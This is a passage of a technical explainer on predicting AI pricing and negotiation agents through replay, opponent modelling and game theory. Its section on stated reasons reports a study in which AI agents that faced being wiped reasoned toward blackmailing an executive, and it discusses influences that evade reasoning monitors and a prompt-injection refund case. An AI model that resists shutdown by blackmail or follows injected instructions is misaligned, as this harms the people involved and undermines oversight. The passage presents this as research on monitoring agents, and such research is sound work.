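Unlike an army studying an enemy general, a developer can watch a software agent face the same decision many times. The developer saves the agent's state at a decision point, restores it as often as they like and lets the agent continue each time.

The saved state has to include more than the conversation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) also stores the agent's memory and notes, the state of the simulated customer, the databases behind the agent's tools and whose turn comes next. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system with a separate "fork" operation that gives each attempt its own copy of the environment, so attempts can't interfere with each other.

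A developer could use this to measure how much a rival's proposal matters. The developer restores the market to the moment just before the message arrives, runs 100 continuations and sorts them using the written definitions of the courses. They then do the same from the moment just after the message. If 12 of the first hundred runs and 58 of the second hundred end in explicit agreement, the message has raised the probability of that outcome by about 0.46, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12. The same runs can replace some of the guesses in the Bayesian table. If identical prices appear for three rounds in 80% of the runs that end in agreement, the likelihood of that pattern given agreement is 0.8.

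The developer can also change one thing in a run and leave everything before it the same. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes a single document from an agent's search results and replays the run from that step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes C3, a method for groups of cooperating agents. C3 holds the history fixed, samples different messages from one agent and measures how well the group does. In a market, the developer could change a proposed price floor in the same way and measure the average price.

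Such comparisons need a control, because an agent may act differently on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failed runs in which small language models handled refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online retailer. A second model diagnosed each failure by choosing one step and a replacement action. The software restored the run to that step, checking that every earlier observation was identical, and the original agent continued five times from the replacement action. As a control, it also continued five times after repeating its original action. When the control was run at randomly chosen steps, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, although every original run had failed. The best of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control.

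A single pair of runs therefore proves very little. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file on its third turn and went on to fix a bug. In a second run from the same point, it read the documentation instead and failed. The paper warns that one pair of random continuations can't establish that reading the test file made the difference.

### Small differences and visible choices

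An analyst who uses the event matrix assumes that the courses separate at recognisable moments, such as when a proposal arrives. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a token that seems trivial could decide the outcome long before the agent makes a visible choice.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested this on GPT-3.5, using 30 examples from each of seven tasks. They had the model write one answer to each question. At every token in that answer, they took each alternative that the model gave at least a 5% probability and had the model finish the text from there 30 times. They used a second model to extract the final answers, which gave them a probability distribution over final answers at every token. They then used a statistical model to detect sudden changes in that distribution from one token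 to the next.

In one example, the model was asked to identify an actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. This kind of fork can also occur at a less expected token than a name, such as an opening bracket in one mathematics problem.

The share of answers with at least one sudden change ranged from none in a coin-flipping task to 63% in a task of joining the last letters of names. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that a text would reach its end without the model choosing an alternative token that sharply changed the likely outcome. The averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.33, and the coin-flipping task scored only 0.20 even though none of its answers had a sudden change. An observer who studies only the text the model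 wrote can therefore miss points where a different token would have sharply changed the likely outcome.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and these were short answers written without tools. Some evidence suggests that agents also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) took away the first action a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run in only 28% of pairs, and the two runs were often on quite different pages. But removing an action is a larger change than swapping a bracket, and two runs can take different routes to the same result.

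Resampling every token is expensive. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens, or $2, for each short answer. A cheaper approach is to look for places where the model's uncertainty about its next token jumps. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) found that restarting mathematics solutions at the largest jumps produced much more varied continuations and conclusions than restarting them at the smallest. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) objects that this measures uncertainty about wording rather than about the outcome. A pricing agent might give "cut" and "reduce" similar probabilities even when the price itself is settled. The paper cites an earlier test in which choosing forks by uncertainty beat choosing them at random by only 2.1 percentage points. Jumps in uncertainty are probably a reasonable way to decide where to resample first, but the developer still has to check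 whether the outcomes change.

A developer can test whether a visible choice only carries out an earlier decision by restoring the agent at both points and comparing how the continuations end. If 90% of continuations started before a proposal arrives end in agreement, the proposal wasn't the decision point. If an operator can't restore the agents, its event matrix shows only where differences become visible, which may be some time after they arise.

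### Stated reasons as indicators

A stated reason is a poor indicator if the agent would have done the same thing without writing it, even if it looks informative. This could be true of the earlier seller's remark that stable pricing fosters cooperation.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, checked this for a scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. They collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 continuations from each sentence. Because a model may repeat a removed idea a few lines later, they also kept resampling until the idea did not return and measured the effect only in those runs.

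Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them had almost no effect on what the models did. The distribution of outcomes changed by about 0.001 to 0.003 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation, since a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes. They also tested only one blackmail scenario. Still, a monitor that checks only for stated motives could miss the sentences that have more effect on an agent's actions.

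An influence can also shape a trace without appearing in it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They took 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint, copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An instruction like "protect our margins" could work in the same way, pushing each step of a pricing agent's reasoning slightly towards a high price without leaving any single sentence for a monitor to catch.

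A developer might test whether a reason affects the model's behavior by writing a contrary sentence into the trace. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences, and sentences from other traces, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the blackmail. A handwritten test can therefore make a reason look less important than it is.

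An agent's actions may be better evidence than its stated reasons. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tried to predict whether an agent's run would succeed using only its actions and the responses from its environment. They ran three models 50 times on each task and kept the tasks in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Trained on about 33 labelled runs of the same task, the best simple classifier reached an AUC between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of task. The agents' written reasoning added no useful information. Predicting success is a different problem from distinguishing silent matching from an agreement, and a forecaster won't always have dozens of earlier runs. Still, these results are a good reason to give an agent's price cut more weight than its explanation of the cut.

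The traces are still worth reading for plans, because a developer can count how often the agent carries them out and use that count to estimate a likelihood for Bayes' rule.

### Acting before the agents do

A pricing agent that can change prices hourly could receive a proposal, accept it and raise its prices before anyone at the marketplace has read the message. Resampling at that moment won't help much, since Macar and colleagues consider that their own method requires too much computation for real-time monitoring. The developer has to resample beforehand and use the results to choose indicators that a simple program can check as the agents run.

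It also helps to know the last moment at which intervening would work. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah restores such a run at each step and lets the agent decide again. Repeating an early step also repeats every later one, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still significantly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. After that point, the run is more or less certain to end badly. Shah has tested the rule only on small artificial models where the right answer is known, so how well it works on real agents is not yet known.

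Canale and Soulis tested intervention during the run by having five models supervise 87 recorded runs, 62 of which were heading for failure. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action go ahead or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the average success rate by 29.1 percentage points, after a penalty of five points for each intervention. It intervened unnecessarily in two of the 25 runs that were going to succeed.

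A model that explained failures well did not necessarily prevent them as well. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw a whole failed run, but by only 30.6 points on the same runs when it had to act as they unfolded. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. An operator that chooses a monitoring system because it explains past price agreements well could find that it performs worse on live ones.

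The operator can also prepare its response in advance. For example, it could hold any message that mentions a minimum price until a second program has checked it. Or it could limit sellers to one price change a day, which would give its staff more time to catch an agreement and react. But as in the earlier undercutting example, the limit would also give each seller more reason to break an agreement, so the operator would have to estimate its probabilities again.

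## Opponent modelling: inferring a strategy from past behaviour

A seller can't copy a rival's agent, but it can record what the agent does. Opponent modelling turns such records into predictions. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal or a label like "aggressive". The name comes from early work on chess and other competitive games, but the modelled agent can also be a teammate or a customer.

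Every method assumes something about the other agent, such as that it always does the same thing in the same situation, that its behaviour stays fixed over time, or that the observer knows which facts it takes into account. If the agent's responses are fixed, one observation is enough to show what it does in a given situation. The assumption of fixed responses is wrong for the sellers in Bichler's experiments that drew their prices from a distribution.

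### Counting past actions

Policy reconstruction uses a record of an agent's past situations and actions to estimate the probability of each possible next action. The simplest version, Brown's "fictitious play" of 1951, only counts how often the agent has taken each action. If a buyer's agent has rejected six of ten offers, the predicted probability that it will reject the next one is 0.6. Most agents respond to their circumstances, so later methods keep a separate count for each kind of situation.

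Deciding what counts as a situation is difficult. Suppose a seller's next price depends on its rival's last five moves, each of which could be up, down or unchanged. That gives 3⁵ = 243 situations, and a forecaster who sees one move a day needs at least eight months to see each of them once. Counting by the last move alone leaves only three situations, so observations of each accumulate quickly, but this model can't represent an agent that retaliates only after two cuts in a row. Some methods choose how much history to use automatically. One that Albrecht and Stone describe looks for the shortest stretch of history that predicts the agent's moves nearly as well as the longest.

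Other methods help when data is limited. Case-based methods fill a gap in the record with the agent's behaviour in similar situations, which requires a definition of "similar". A forecaster can also start with imaginary observations. If the agent has rejected two offers out of two, the raw count puts the probability of rejection at 1, but adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection gives a more sensible estimate of 3/4. If the agent's behaviour may be changing, the forecaster can give recent actions more weight.

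Policy reconstruction can learn almost any pattern, but it often needs many observations before its predictions are useful. For example, a seller that deals with a new buyer's agent for only one afternoon won't have enough observations to predict what it will do.

### Choosing among known types

Type-based reasoning needs less data because it starts from a list of complete behaviours, called types. Each type gives a probability for every action after any history. The types may come from an expert, from agents met earlier or from an analysis of the task. The forecaster gives each type a prior probability and updates it after every action:

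P(type | H) ∝ P(type) × P(a₁ | h₁, type) × P(a₂ | h₂, type) × … × P(aₜ | hₜ, type)

Here aₖ is the agent's kth action, hₖ is the history before it, and ∝ means "proportional to". The formula is Bayes' rule again, applied to one agent's actions.

Suppose two agents are dividing a sum of money, and the one making offers thinks the other is either lenient or strict. A lenient responder rejects an offer of 45% with probability 0.1, and a strict one rejects it with probability 0.9. Most responders so far have been lenient, so the priors are 0.7 for lenient and 0.3 for strict. The responder then rejects two such offers.

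| | Prior | After one rejection | After two rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Strict | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

After the second rejection, the products are 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.007 and 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243. Dividing 0.243 by their sum gives a probability of 0.97 that the agent is the type that usually rejects. Weighting each type's probability of rejection by these beliefs, the forecaster predicts another rejection with probability 0.88. Counting with imaginary observations gave only 0.75 from the same two rejections. The extra confidence comes from the list of types and is justified only if that list is good.

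A type can be a simple rule or a black box, such as another AI agent, as long as it returns probabilities for the agent's actions. But if a type gives zero probability to an action the agent then takes, the type's own probability falls to zero and stays there, however well it fits everything else the agent does. A forecaster should therefore make sure every type gives every possible action some probability, if only because software malfunctions.

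BEACON, a method described in Mirakhor's (2026) thesis on how agents coordinate, obtains its types from data. It sorts recorded games into groups that follow different conventions and trains a specialist for each. When paired with a new partner, BEACON simulates possible continuations based on its current beliefs about that partner and adapts as they play. In tests on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own, it achieved state-of-the-art results with unfamiliar partners, using up to five times fewer training frames than strong competing methods.

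### When the true type is missing

Suppose the responder is neither lenient nor strict and rejects 45% offers half the time, at random. Each rejection multiplies the odds of "strict" by nine and each acceptance divides them by nine, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If the responder rejects six offers out of ten, the forecaster ends up 97% sure that it is strict. If it rejects four, the forecaster ends up more than 99% sure that it is lenient. An even split, which happens about a quarter of the time, leaves the beliefs at 0.7 and 0.3. Otherwise, the forecaster is at least 97% sure of a false description. Its forecasts of the next response then have an expected Brier score of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5.

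The missing type can also be perfectly predictable. For example, an agent might reject the first two offers in every game and accept the third. The list contains no type whose behaviour depends on the round number, so with two rejections for each acceptance, the forecaster becomes more convinced with every game that the agent is strict, and it fails to predict any of the acceptances.

Albrecht and Stone explain that the probabilities measure how well each type predicts the agent's actions relative to the other types on the list, so looking at them won't reveal the mistake. A type can have nearly all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as it never assigned zero probability to an action the agent took.

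The forecaster therefore has to test each type on its own. A strict responder would accept four or more of ten offers with probability 0.013, and a lenient one would reject six or more with probability about 0.00015. Both types look like poor explanations, so the forecaster should look for another type or fall back on a cautious default strategy.

The forecaster can also put a vague type on the list from the beginning, as the operator did with "none of these". Suppose the vague type rejects half of all offers and gets a prior of 0.10, which lowers the priors of the other two types to 0.63 and 0.27. After six rejections and four acceptances, the vague type has a probability of 0.87. This protection slows learning when the original list was right, since two rejections in a row now raise the probability of "strict" to 0.87 instead of 0.97.

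An agent can sometimes perform well even when the other agents' true types are missing from its list. Albrecht and Stone report experiments in a simulated pursuit game in which an agent did so because its list included sufficiently similar types. The problem in the example arises because the list has only two types, both extreme.

### Inferring plans and goals

The methods so far predict an agent's actions without inferring its goals. Plan recognition finds the plans and goals that could explain the actions already observed. Many versions search a plan library, which breaks each goal into steps and may specify their order. In a library for the marketplace, the plan for taking over a product category might be to buy extra stock, then sell below cost, and raise prices once rivals have left. An observer who sees the extra stock and the low prices can predict the price increase before it happens,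 which they couldn't do by counting past price changes.

These predictions are useful over a long horizon but often imprecise about the next move. A plan may allow several steps in any order, so the observer may know which steps remain but not which comes next. Writing the plan library is also tedious, and an agent may follow a plan that isn't in it. Most of these methods assume that the agent doesn't know anyone is watching, which Albrecht and Stone call "keyhole" recognition. That assumption is doubtful in a market, where a pricing agent posts its prices for rivals to see.

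Goal inference replaces the library with a list of possible goals and a model of the environment, including how much effort each action takes. For each goal, the observer compares the best plan overall with the best plan that includes the observed actions. A goal becomes less likely if those actions would add a lot of effort to reaching it.

Suppose an AI agent buys drinks for $1.50 and starts selling them for $1.40. This is a mistake if the agent wants profit this week, but sensible if it wants the most customers. Suppose the operator gives these goals priors of 0.8 and 0.2, and gives the price cut a likelihood of 0.02 under the profit goal and 0.3 under the customer goal. The probability that the agent wants the most customers then rises from 0.2 to 0.06 ÷ (0.016 + 0.06), or about 0.79.

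The weakness is the assumption that agents pursue their goals competently. The agent described earlier sold drinks for 20 cents because it had misread an invoice. An observer would infer that it wanted customers even at a loss, when it actually wanted profit. Some later methods infer an agent's beliefs together with its goals. That would help here, but the observer would have to distinguish between more possibilities with the same evidence.

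A related approach, utility reconstruction, uses an agent's choices to estimate how much it values different things. A buyer's agent that repeatedly gives up a discount to get faster delivery probably values speed highly, and the seller can use this to predict how the agent will answer an offer it has never received. Researchers have used this approach a lot in automated negotiation, usually assuming that the agent's total satisfaction is a weighted sum of its satisfaction with each issue.

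### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

In recursive reasoning, a forecaster predicts an agent's next action by simulating how the agent decides, including what it expects others to do. The simulation uses each side's payoffs and beliefs. The nesting could continue indefinitely ("I think that you think that I think"), so the forecaster stops at a chosen depth and makes a simple assumption there, for instance that the agent at the bottom acts at random.

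A guessing game shows how it works. Everyone picks a number from 1 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to 80% of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 40. If the others have all worked this out, they will choose 40 and the best choice is 32. One more step gives about 26. (This ignores the small effect of a player's own number on the average.)

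Thinking further ahead doesn't always help. If most players pick at random, the target is about 40, so a player who reasons further and chooses 26 will be further from it than one who stopped at 40. According to Albrecht and Stone, Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to a large amount of data from human players and found that people reason about 1.5 steps deep on average. De Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents compete against each other and found no significant benefit from going deeper than two levels.

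Language models can also reason recursively when prompted to. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents play the guessing game. An agent with a recursive prompt won 84% of its games against agents with no special reasoning method, but only 42% against a mixture of agents with more elaborate methods. Recursive reasoning seems to work well when the forecaster's estimate of the opponent's reasoning depth is roughly correct. It also takes a lot of computation and assumes that the other agent chooses the best action given its beliefs.

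| Family | Inputs | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Past situations and actions | Probability of each next action | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Past actions, a list of types and a prior for each | Probability of each type and of the next action | Can become confident in a wrong type if the right one is missing |
| Plan recognition | Actions so far and a library of plans | Plans and goals that fit the actions | The library may not contain the agent's plan |
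| Goal inference | Actions so far, possible goals and a model of the environment | Probability of each goal | Assumes that the agent pursues its goal competently |
| Recursive reasoning | Each side's payoffs and beliefs, and a depth | Next action | Assumes a rational agent, and computation grows with depth |

Forecasters can combine these families. For example, they can include in a list of types a policy that they are still reconstructing from the agent's behaviour. The existing types provide reasonable predictions in the first few rounds, and forecasters can switch to the reconstructed policy if none of them fits.

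### Predicting 91 unfamiliar agents

Shapira and colleagues tested how well a forecaster can predict language-model agents it has not encountered before. The agents played two games, sending a written message with each offer. In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and in most versions delay reduces what at least one of them receives. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item, often without knowing what it is worth to the other side. The forecaster had to predict whether an agent would accept the current offer and, separately, what the agent would offer next.

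The forecaster learned from 13 source agents, which had the same prompts but used different models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2. Together they had made about 197,000 decisions to accept or reject an offer. The 91 target agents differed mainly in their scaffolds. They came from a student competition in December 2025, in which 34 teams built agents with their own prompts, control code and fixed rules.

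The researchers treated each decision as a row in a table. The columns held:

- the state of the game, such as the round, the current offer and up to five earlier offers with the responses to them
- a numerical summary of the messages in the current round
- a marker of which agent was deciding
- features from what they call the Observer

The Observer is a small language model, with one to three billion parameters, that reads the public state of the game and the dialogue. Its prompt ends just before it would have to write "accept" or "reject". At that point, the researchers recorded its hidden state, the numbers inside the network, and ignored the answer it was about to give. The Observer was not trained further and never saw the target's earlier games.

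A separate model called TabPFN, pretrained to work with tables in general, made the predictions. Given rows with known answers, it can predict the answer for a new row without further training. For each target, it received up to 3,000 rows from the source agents, plus every decision from some of the target's own past games. As in type-based reasoning, the source agents provide general knowledge and the target's games show how it differs from them, but TabPFN isn't limited to choosing among the 13 source agents.

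The researchers compared this system with two alternatives. One was the same table without the Observer's features. The other was direct prompting, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash read the current game and the target's past games and simply predicted the decision. These are the AUC scores for predicting acceptance, where 0.5 is guesswork:

| Past games of the target | Bargaining, with an Observer | Negotiation, with the Qwen3 Observer | Negotiation, direct prompting |
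|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

After 16 bargaining games, the best Observer version scored 0.831, compared with 0.791 for the table without the Observer and about 0.770 for direct prompting. In negotiation, the corresponding scores were 0.852, 0.803 and 0.785. The Observer therefore added 4.0 points in bargaining and 4.9 in negotiation, but these gains are for the best of three Observers in each game. The Observer built on Google's Gemma did best in bargaining but added only 2.3 points in negotiation.

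The target's own history mattered far more in bargaining, where the score rose by about 16 points between zero and 16 past games, than in negotiation, where it rose by about four. Removing the marker that separates the target's rows from everyone else's lowered the score by five points in bargaining and only one in negotiation. When negotiating, the agents apparently responded to similar offers in similar ways, so a forecaster could predict an unfamiliar agent fairly well from the terms alone. Game length may also explain part of the difference. Bargaining games lasted six rounds on average and negotiation games 2.6, so 16 bargaining games provided much more evidence about an agent.

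The researchers used R² to score predictions of the next offer's size. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. In bargaining after 16 games, the Observer raised the median R² from 0.622 to about 0.675. On a $10,000 split, this reduced the typical error from $552 to $473, or 14%. The Observer made no clear difference in negotiation, where the table without it already scored 0.857. Direct prompting did badly, with a median R² of −0.3 in bargaining, worse than always giving the average.

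The Gemma Observer's own probability of acceptance was a poor forecast, scoring 0.548 in bargaining and 0.403 in negotiation. Its hidden state therefore contained useful information that was missing from its answers. The summary of the messages added almost nothing once the Observer was included, and removing it raised the bargaining score slightly, from 0.831 to 0.833. The structured facts of the game were the most important input overall. Without them, the negotiation score fell from 0.826 to 0.615.

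All 91 target agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, so the results show that a forecaster can apply what it has learned to new scaffolds around one family of models. They don't show whether it could do the same for a new family. If these models share habits, such as accepting any offer close to an even split, a forecaster could do well by learning those habits and little about each agent. A marketplace with sellers built on models from several developers would be a harder test.

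The 91 agents are also not all independent, because teams submitted revised versions between stages and each version counted separately. The researchers could evaluate predictions of acceptance for only 72 agents in bargaining and 39 in negotiation, and predictions of offers for only 78 in bargaining and 20 in negotiation. They published AUC but no Brier scores, so an operator can't tell from the results whether offers given a 0.8 chance of acceptance were accepted 80% of the time.

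The comparison with direct prompting is weaker than it looks because Gemini had its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a small trial with reasoning turned on and five agents per game, direct prompting slightly beat the Observer system in bargaining after eight games (0.860 to 0.857) and clearly beat it in negotiation with no past games (0.700 to 0.623). The Observer system still won after 16 games, by 0.881 to 0.806 in bargaining and 0.750 to 0.642 in negotiation. Stronger reasoning models have appeared since and might close the gap.

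### Language models that build opponent models

In direct prompting, a language model has to work out how an opponent behaves and predict its next move in one step. Several researchers have tried to separate these tasks while still using a language model for both.

Yu, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games*, gave each opponent its own model. Their system, EMO, uses two levels of feedback to refine these models and keep them consistent with one another. Consistency matters in the games they tested because several players hide information and one player's guilt may imply another's innocence. In their tests, agents made better decisions with separate models than with a single model for all opponents. Separate models could also help in a market where one seller is keeping to an agreement and another is about to break it.

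Cao and colleagues object that EMO still doesn't represent how an opponent decides. Their system, SOM, builds a structural causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram starts with an arrow from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. After each round, a language model reads what the opponent did and suggests a reason, such as that the opponent was adjusting to the agent's last move. In that case, SOM adds "adjustment" to the diagram as an intermediate step. It merges suggestions that mean the same thing, counts how often each one comes up and deletes the least frequent.

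To predict the next move, the language model works through the diagram one step at a time. At each step, it receives examples of its own reasoning, taken only from earlier rounds in which it correctly predicted the opponent's action. This filter is imperfect because a correct prediction can follow from a wrong explanation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram's arrows show dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes.

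They added the parts one by one in the guessing game and measured how far the predictions deviated from the opponent's actual choices:

| Version | Prediction deviation | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 43.0% | 4% |
| With arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rare steps deleted | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of past reasoning (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

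The basic diagram accounted for most of the improvement in prediction, even though it only connected what the agent could see to what the opponent did. Across all types of opponent, the full system won 53% of its games, and the second-best method, the recursive prompt, won 45%. The full system's margins of error were about 8 to 14 percentage points against each opponent, so some of the individual comparisons are close.

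An agent can also give its explicit model of an opponent to another agent. Cao and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built for one opponent. Llama's prediction deviation against that opponent fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. A company could similarly pool what its agents learn about a rival, though the pooled model would be out of date if the rival changed its underlying model.

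The tests of EMO, SOM and the Observer used different games and measures, so their scores don't show which method is best. In the two tests that compared prediction methods directly, a language model predicted an opponent better with some structure around it than when it simply read the history and answered. The Observer is the better choice when a forecaster already has data on thousands of decisions by other agents. SOM needs only a few games against the opponent itself, which makes it more practical in a new setting, but each prediction takes several calls to a language model.

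### Recognising a strategy in a repeated game

A forecaster may want to know which strategy a player is using, not only the probability of its next move. In strategy recognition, researchers train a classifier on recorded games labelled by strategy, then apply it to a player whose strategy they don't know. Albrecht and Stone describe a study of the computer game StarCraft in which researchers labelled each recording of expert play with one of six strategies and trained classifiers on how early each player built each kind of unit. Huynh and colleagues (December 2025) have since applied strategy recognition to language models in repeated games. The standard strategies in these games are simple rules, so a computer can play them to produce as much labelled data as needed.

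Suppose two sellers decide each day whether to hold a high price or cut it. The forecaster considers three strategies for the second seller. "Always hold" never cuts. "Tit for tat" holds on the first day and then copies what the rival did the day before. "Grim trigger" holds until the rival cuts once, and then cuts forever. The forecaster allows for a 5% chance that the seller departs from its strategy on any given day.

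| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seller | Hold | Hold | Cut | Hold | Hold |
| Second seller | Hold | Hold | Hold | Cut | Hold |

Tit for tat predicts all five of the second seller's choices. Always hold gets day 4 wrong, and grim trigger gets day 5 wrong. If the three strategies were equally likely at the start, that one mistake makes each of the other two 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times less likely than tit for tat. Tit for tat now has a probability of 19/21, or about 0.90.

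The first three days did not affect this result, because all three strategies lead to the same behaviour until the first seller cuts its price. A forecaster may therefore learn very little from a long record of undisturbed trading about what an agent would do after a price cut. The forecaster needs either a record that includes a disturbance or a way to cause one.

Naming a strategy can also overstate what is known about it. A classifier has to choose one of its labels, so it may label a language-model agent "tit for tat" only because the other labels fit worse. The agent could be copying its rival's last move or reacting to a drop in its own sales, and either rule would produce the same behaviour over the five days. The two rules would lead to different moves if sales fell for another reason, such as cold weather. The missing-type problem applies here too, and it again helps to test the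 chosen strategy on its own and to include a vague alternative.

### Predicting well and responding well

An agent can predict its opponent correctly and still respond badly. Riemer and colleagues (2024) distinguished two kinds of theory of mind, the psychologists' term for understanding that others have their own beliefs and intentions. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict others, and functional theory of mind is the ability to respond well to those predictions.

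In the guessing game, an agent that correctly predicts an average of 40 should choose about 32. If it chooses 40, it has used the prediction as its answer. Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that agents do something like this. Prediction accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how often an agent wins. Adding intermediate steps to SOM reduced the prediction deviation by only 3.3 points but raised the share of games won from 19% to 51%. Plain GPT-4o had a deviation of 43.0% and won 4% of its games. Llama-3-8B with the borrowed opponent model predicted slightly worse, at 45.8%, but won 31%, apparently against the same opponent.

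A test that only measures how well agents predict their rivals' moves may overestimate how well they compete. A pricing agent that writes "the rival will cut tomorrow" in its notes may also not respond sensibly, so a forecaster needs more than the notes to predict its next price.

Win rates have the opposite problem, since an agent can win without understanding anyone. A newer benchmark by Mirakhor, AmongUs-X, measures winning and understanding separately. It uses the game Among Us, in which most players try to identify a few hidden impostors. Agents from 21 model families played more than 8,700 games and answered questions about their beliefs at fixed points during the meetings where players discuss whom to suspect. Eight measures based on these beliefs cover how well agents detect deception, deceive and influence others, and stick to the facts. Researchers can then check whether an impostor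 won by changing what others believed or for some unrelated reason.

The best response also depends on the payoffs. In the example of the lenient and strict responders, suppose that the sum is $100, that a rejection leaves both sides with nothing, and that both types accept an even split with probability 0.9. An even split is then worth $45 to the agent on average. With the original beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, the responder accepts a 45% offer with probability 0.66, so that offer is worth 0.66 × $55 = $36.30, and the agent should offer an even split. After two rejections, the 45% offer would be worth only about $6.70. The agent's prediction would be much sharper, but it should still offer an even split.

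After one acceptance, the probability of "lenient" rises to 0.95, and a 45% offer is worth $47.50. The agent might therefore make one such offer to learn how the responder reacts. This experiment costs $8.70 at first. If the responder accepts, the agent earns an extra $2.50 in each later game, or $1.65 on average after allowing for possible rejection. On average, the agent recovers the $8.70 after six more games, or sooner if it keeps learning from them.

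Albrecht and Stone warn that experiments meant to reveal an agent's strategy can also change the agent. A responder that receives a low offer may become less trusting and reject offers it would previously have accepted. Some planning methods account for this, but the number of possible futures grows so quickly that they become impractical in complex settings. A seller that cuts its price to learn how a rival responds could start a price war, and may also change the rival's long-term strategy if the rival learns from experience.

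Acting on a precise prediction is also risky because a strategy that is ideal against the predicted opponent can be easy to exploit if the prediction is wrong. Some methods therefore prepare for the worst opponent within a chosen distance of the predicted one. Suppose a responder has accepted nine of ten 45% offers. If that rate holds, the next such offer is worth 0.9 × $55 = $49.50. If the true acceptance rate could be as low as 0.85, the offer is still worth at least $46.75, which is more than the $45 from an even split. If it could be as low as 0.8, the worst case is $44 and the even split is safer. The right distance depends on how much data the agent has and whether the other side could gain by misleading it.

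## Equilibria and learning dynamics as forecasts

Opponent modelling needs a record of what an agent has done. If the sellers are new, the operator has no such record, but it may still know what each seller would earn from each combination of prices. Game theorists use these earnings to make a forecast by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Under any other set of strategies, at least one agent could gain by changing, so the forecast is that the agents will end up at an equilibrium.

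The three sellers from the earlier example buy each drink for $1.50 and split 300 sales a day when their prices are equal. Suppose they set their prices only once. If they all charge $2.15, any one of them could take all the sales by charging $2.14. Undercutting by a cent raises a seller's profit at every shared price down to $1.52, where it would earn $3 instead of $2. At $1.51 no seller gains by changing its price alone, so $1.51 is the forecast. (All three charging $1.50 is also an equilibrium, though nobody earns anything.) Economists call this Bertrand competition.

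The forecast assumes that the operator has the payoffs right. An agent that values customers more than profit might well charge $1.40. The forecast also assumes that each seller correctly predicts what the others will charge and chooses the best response. Agents that learn by trial and error may not need to reason this way, since a seller that keeps losing sales at $1.60 could lower its price without considering its rivals. How the agents learn would then determine whether they reach the equilibrium and how long it takes.

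### When high prices can last

Real sellers meet every day, so a seller that cuts its price today has to consider what the others will do tomorrow. Suppose they all follow grim trigger, described earlier, and price at cost forever once somebody cuts. Let Π be the total daily profit at the high price, n the number of sellers, and δ the discount factor, which is how much a dollar tomorrow is worth today. A seller that holds the price forever earns

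Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π ÷ (n(1 − δ))

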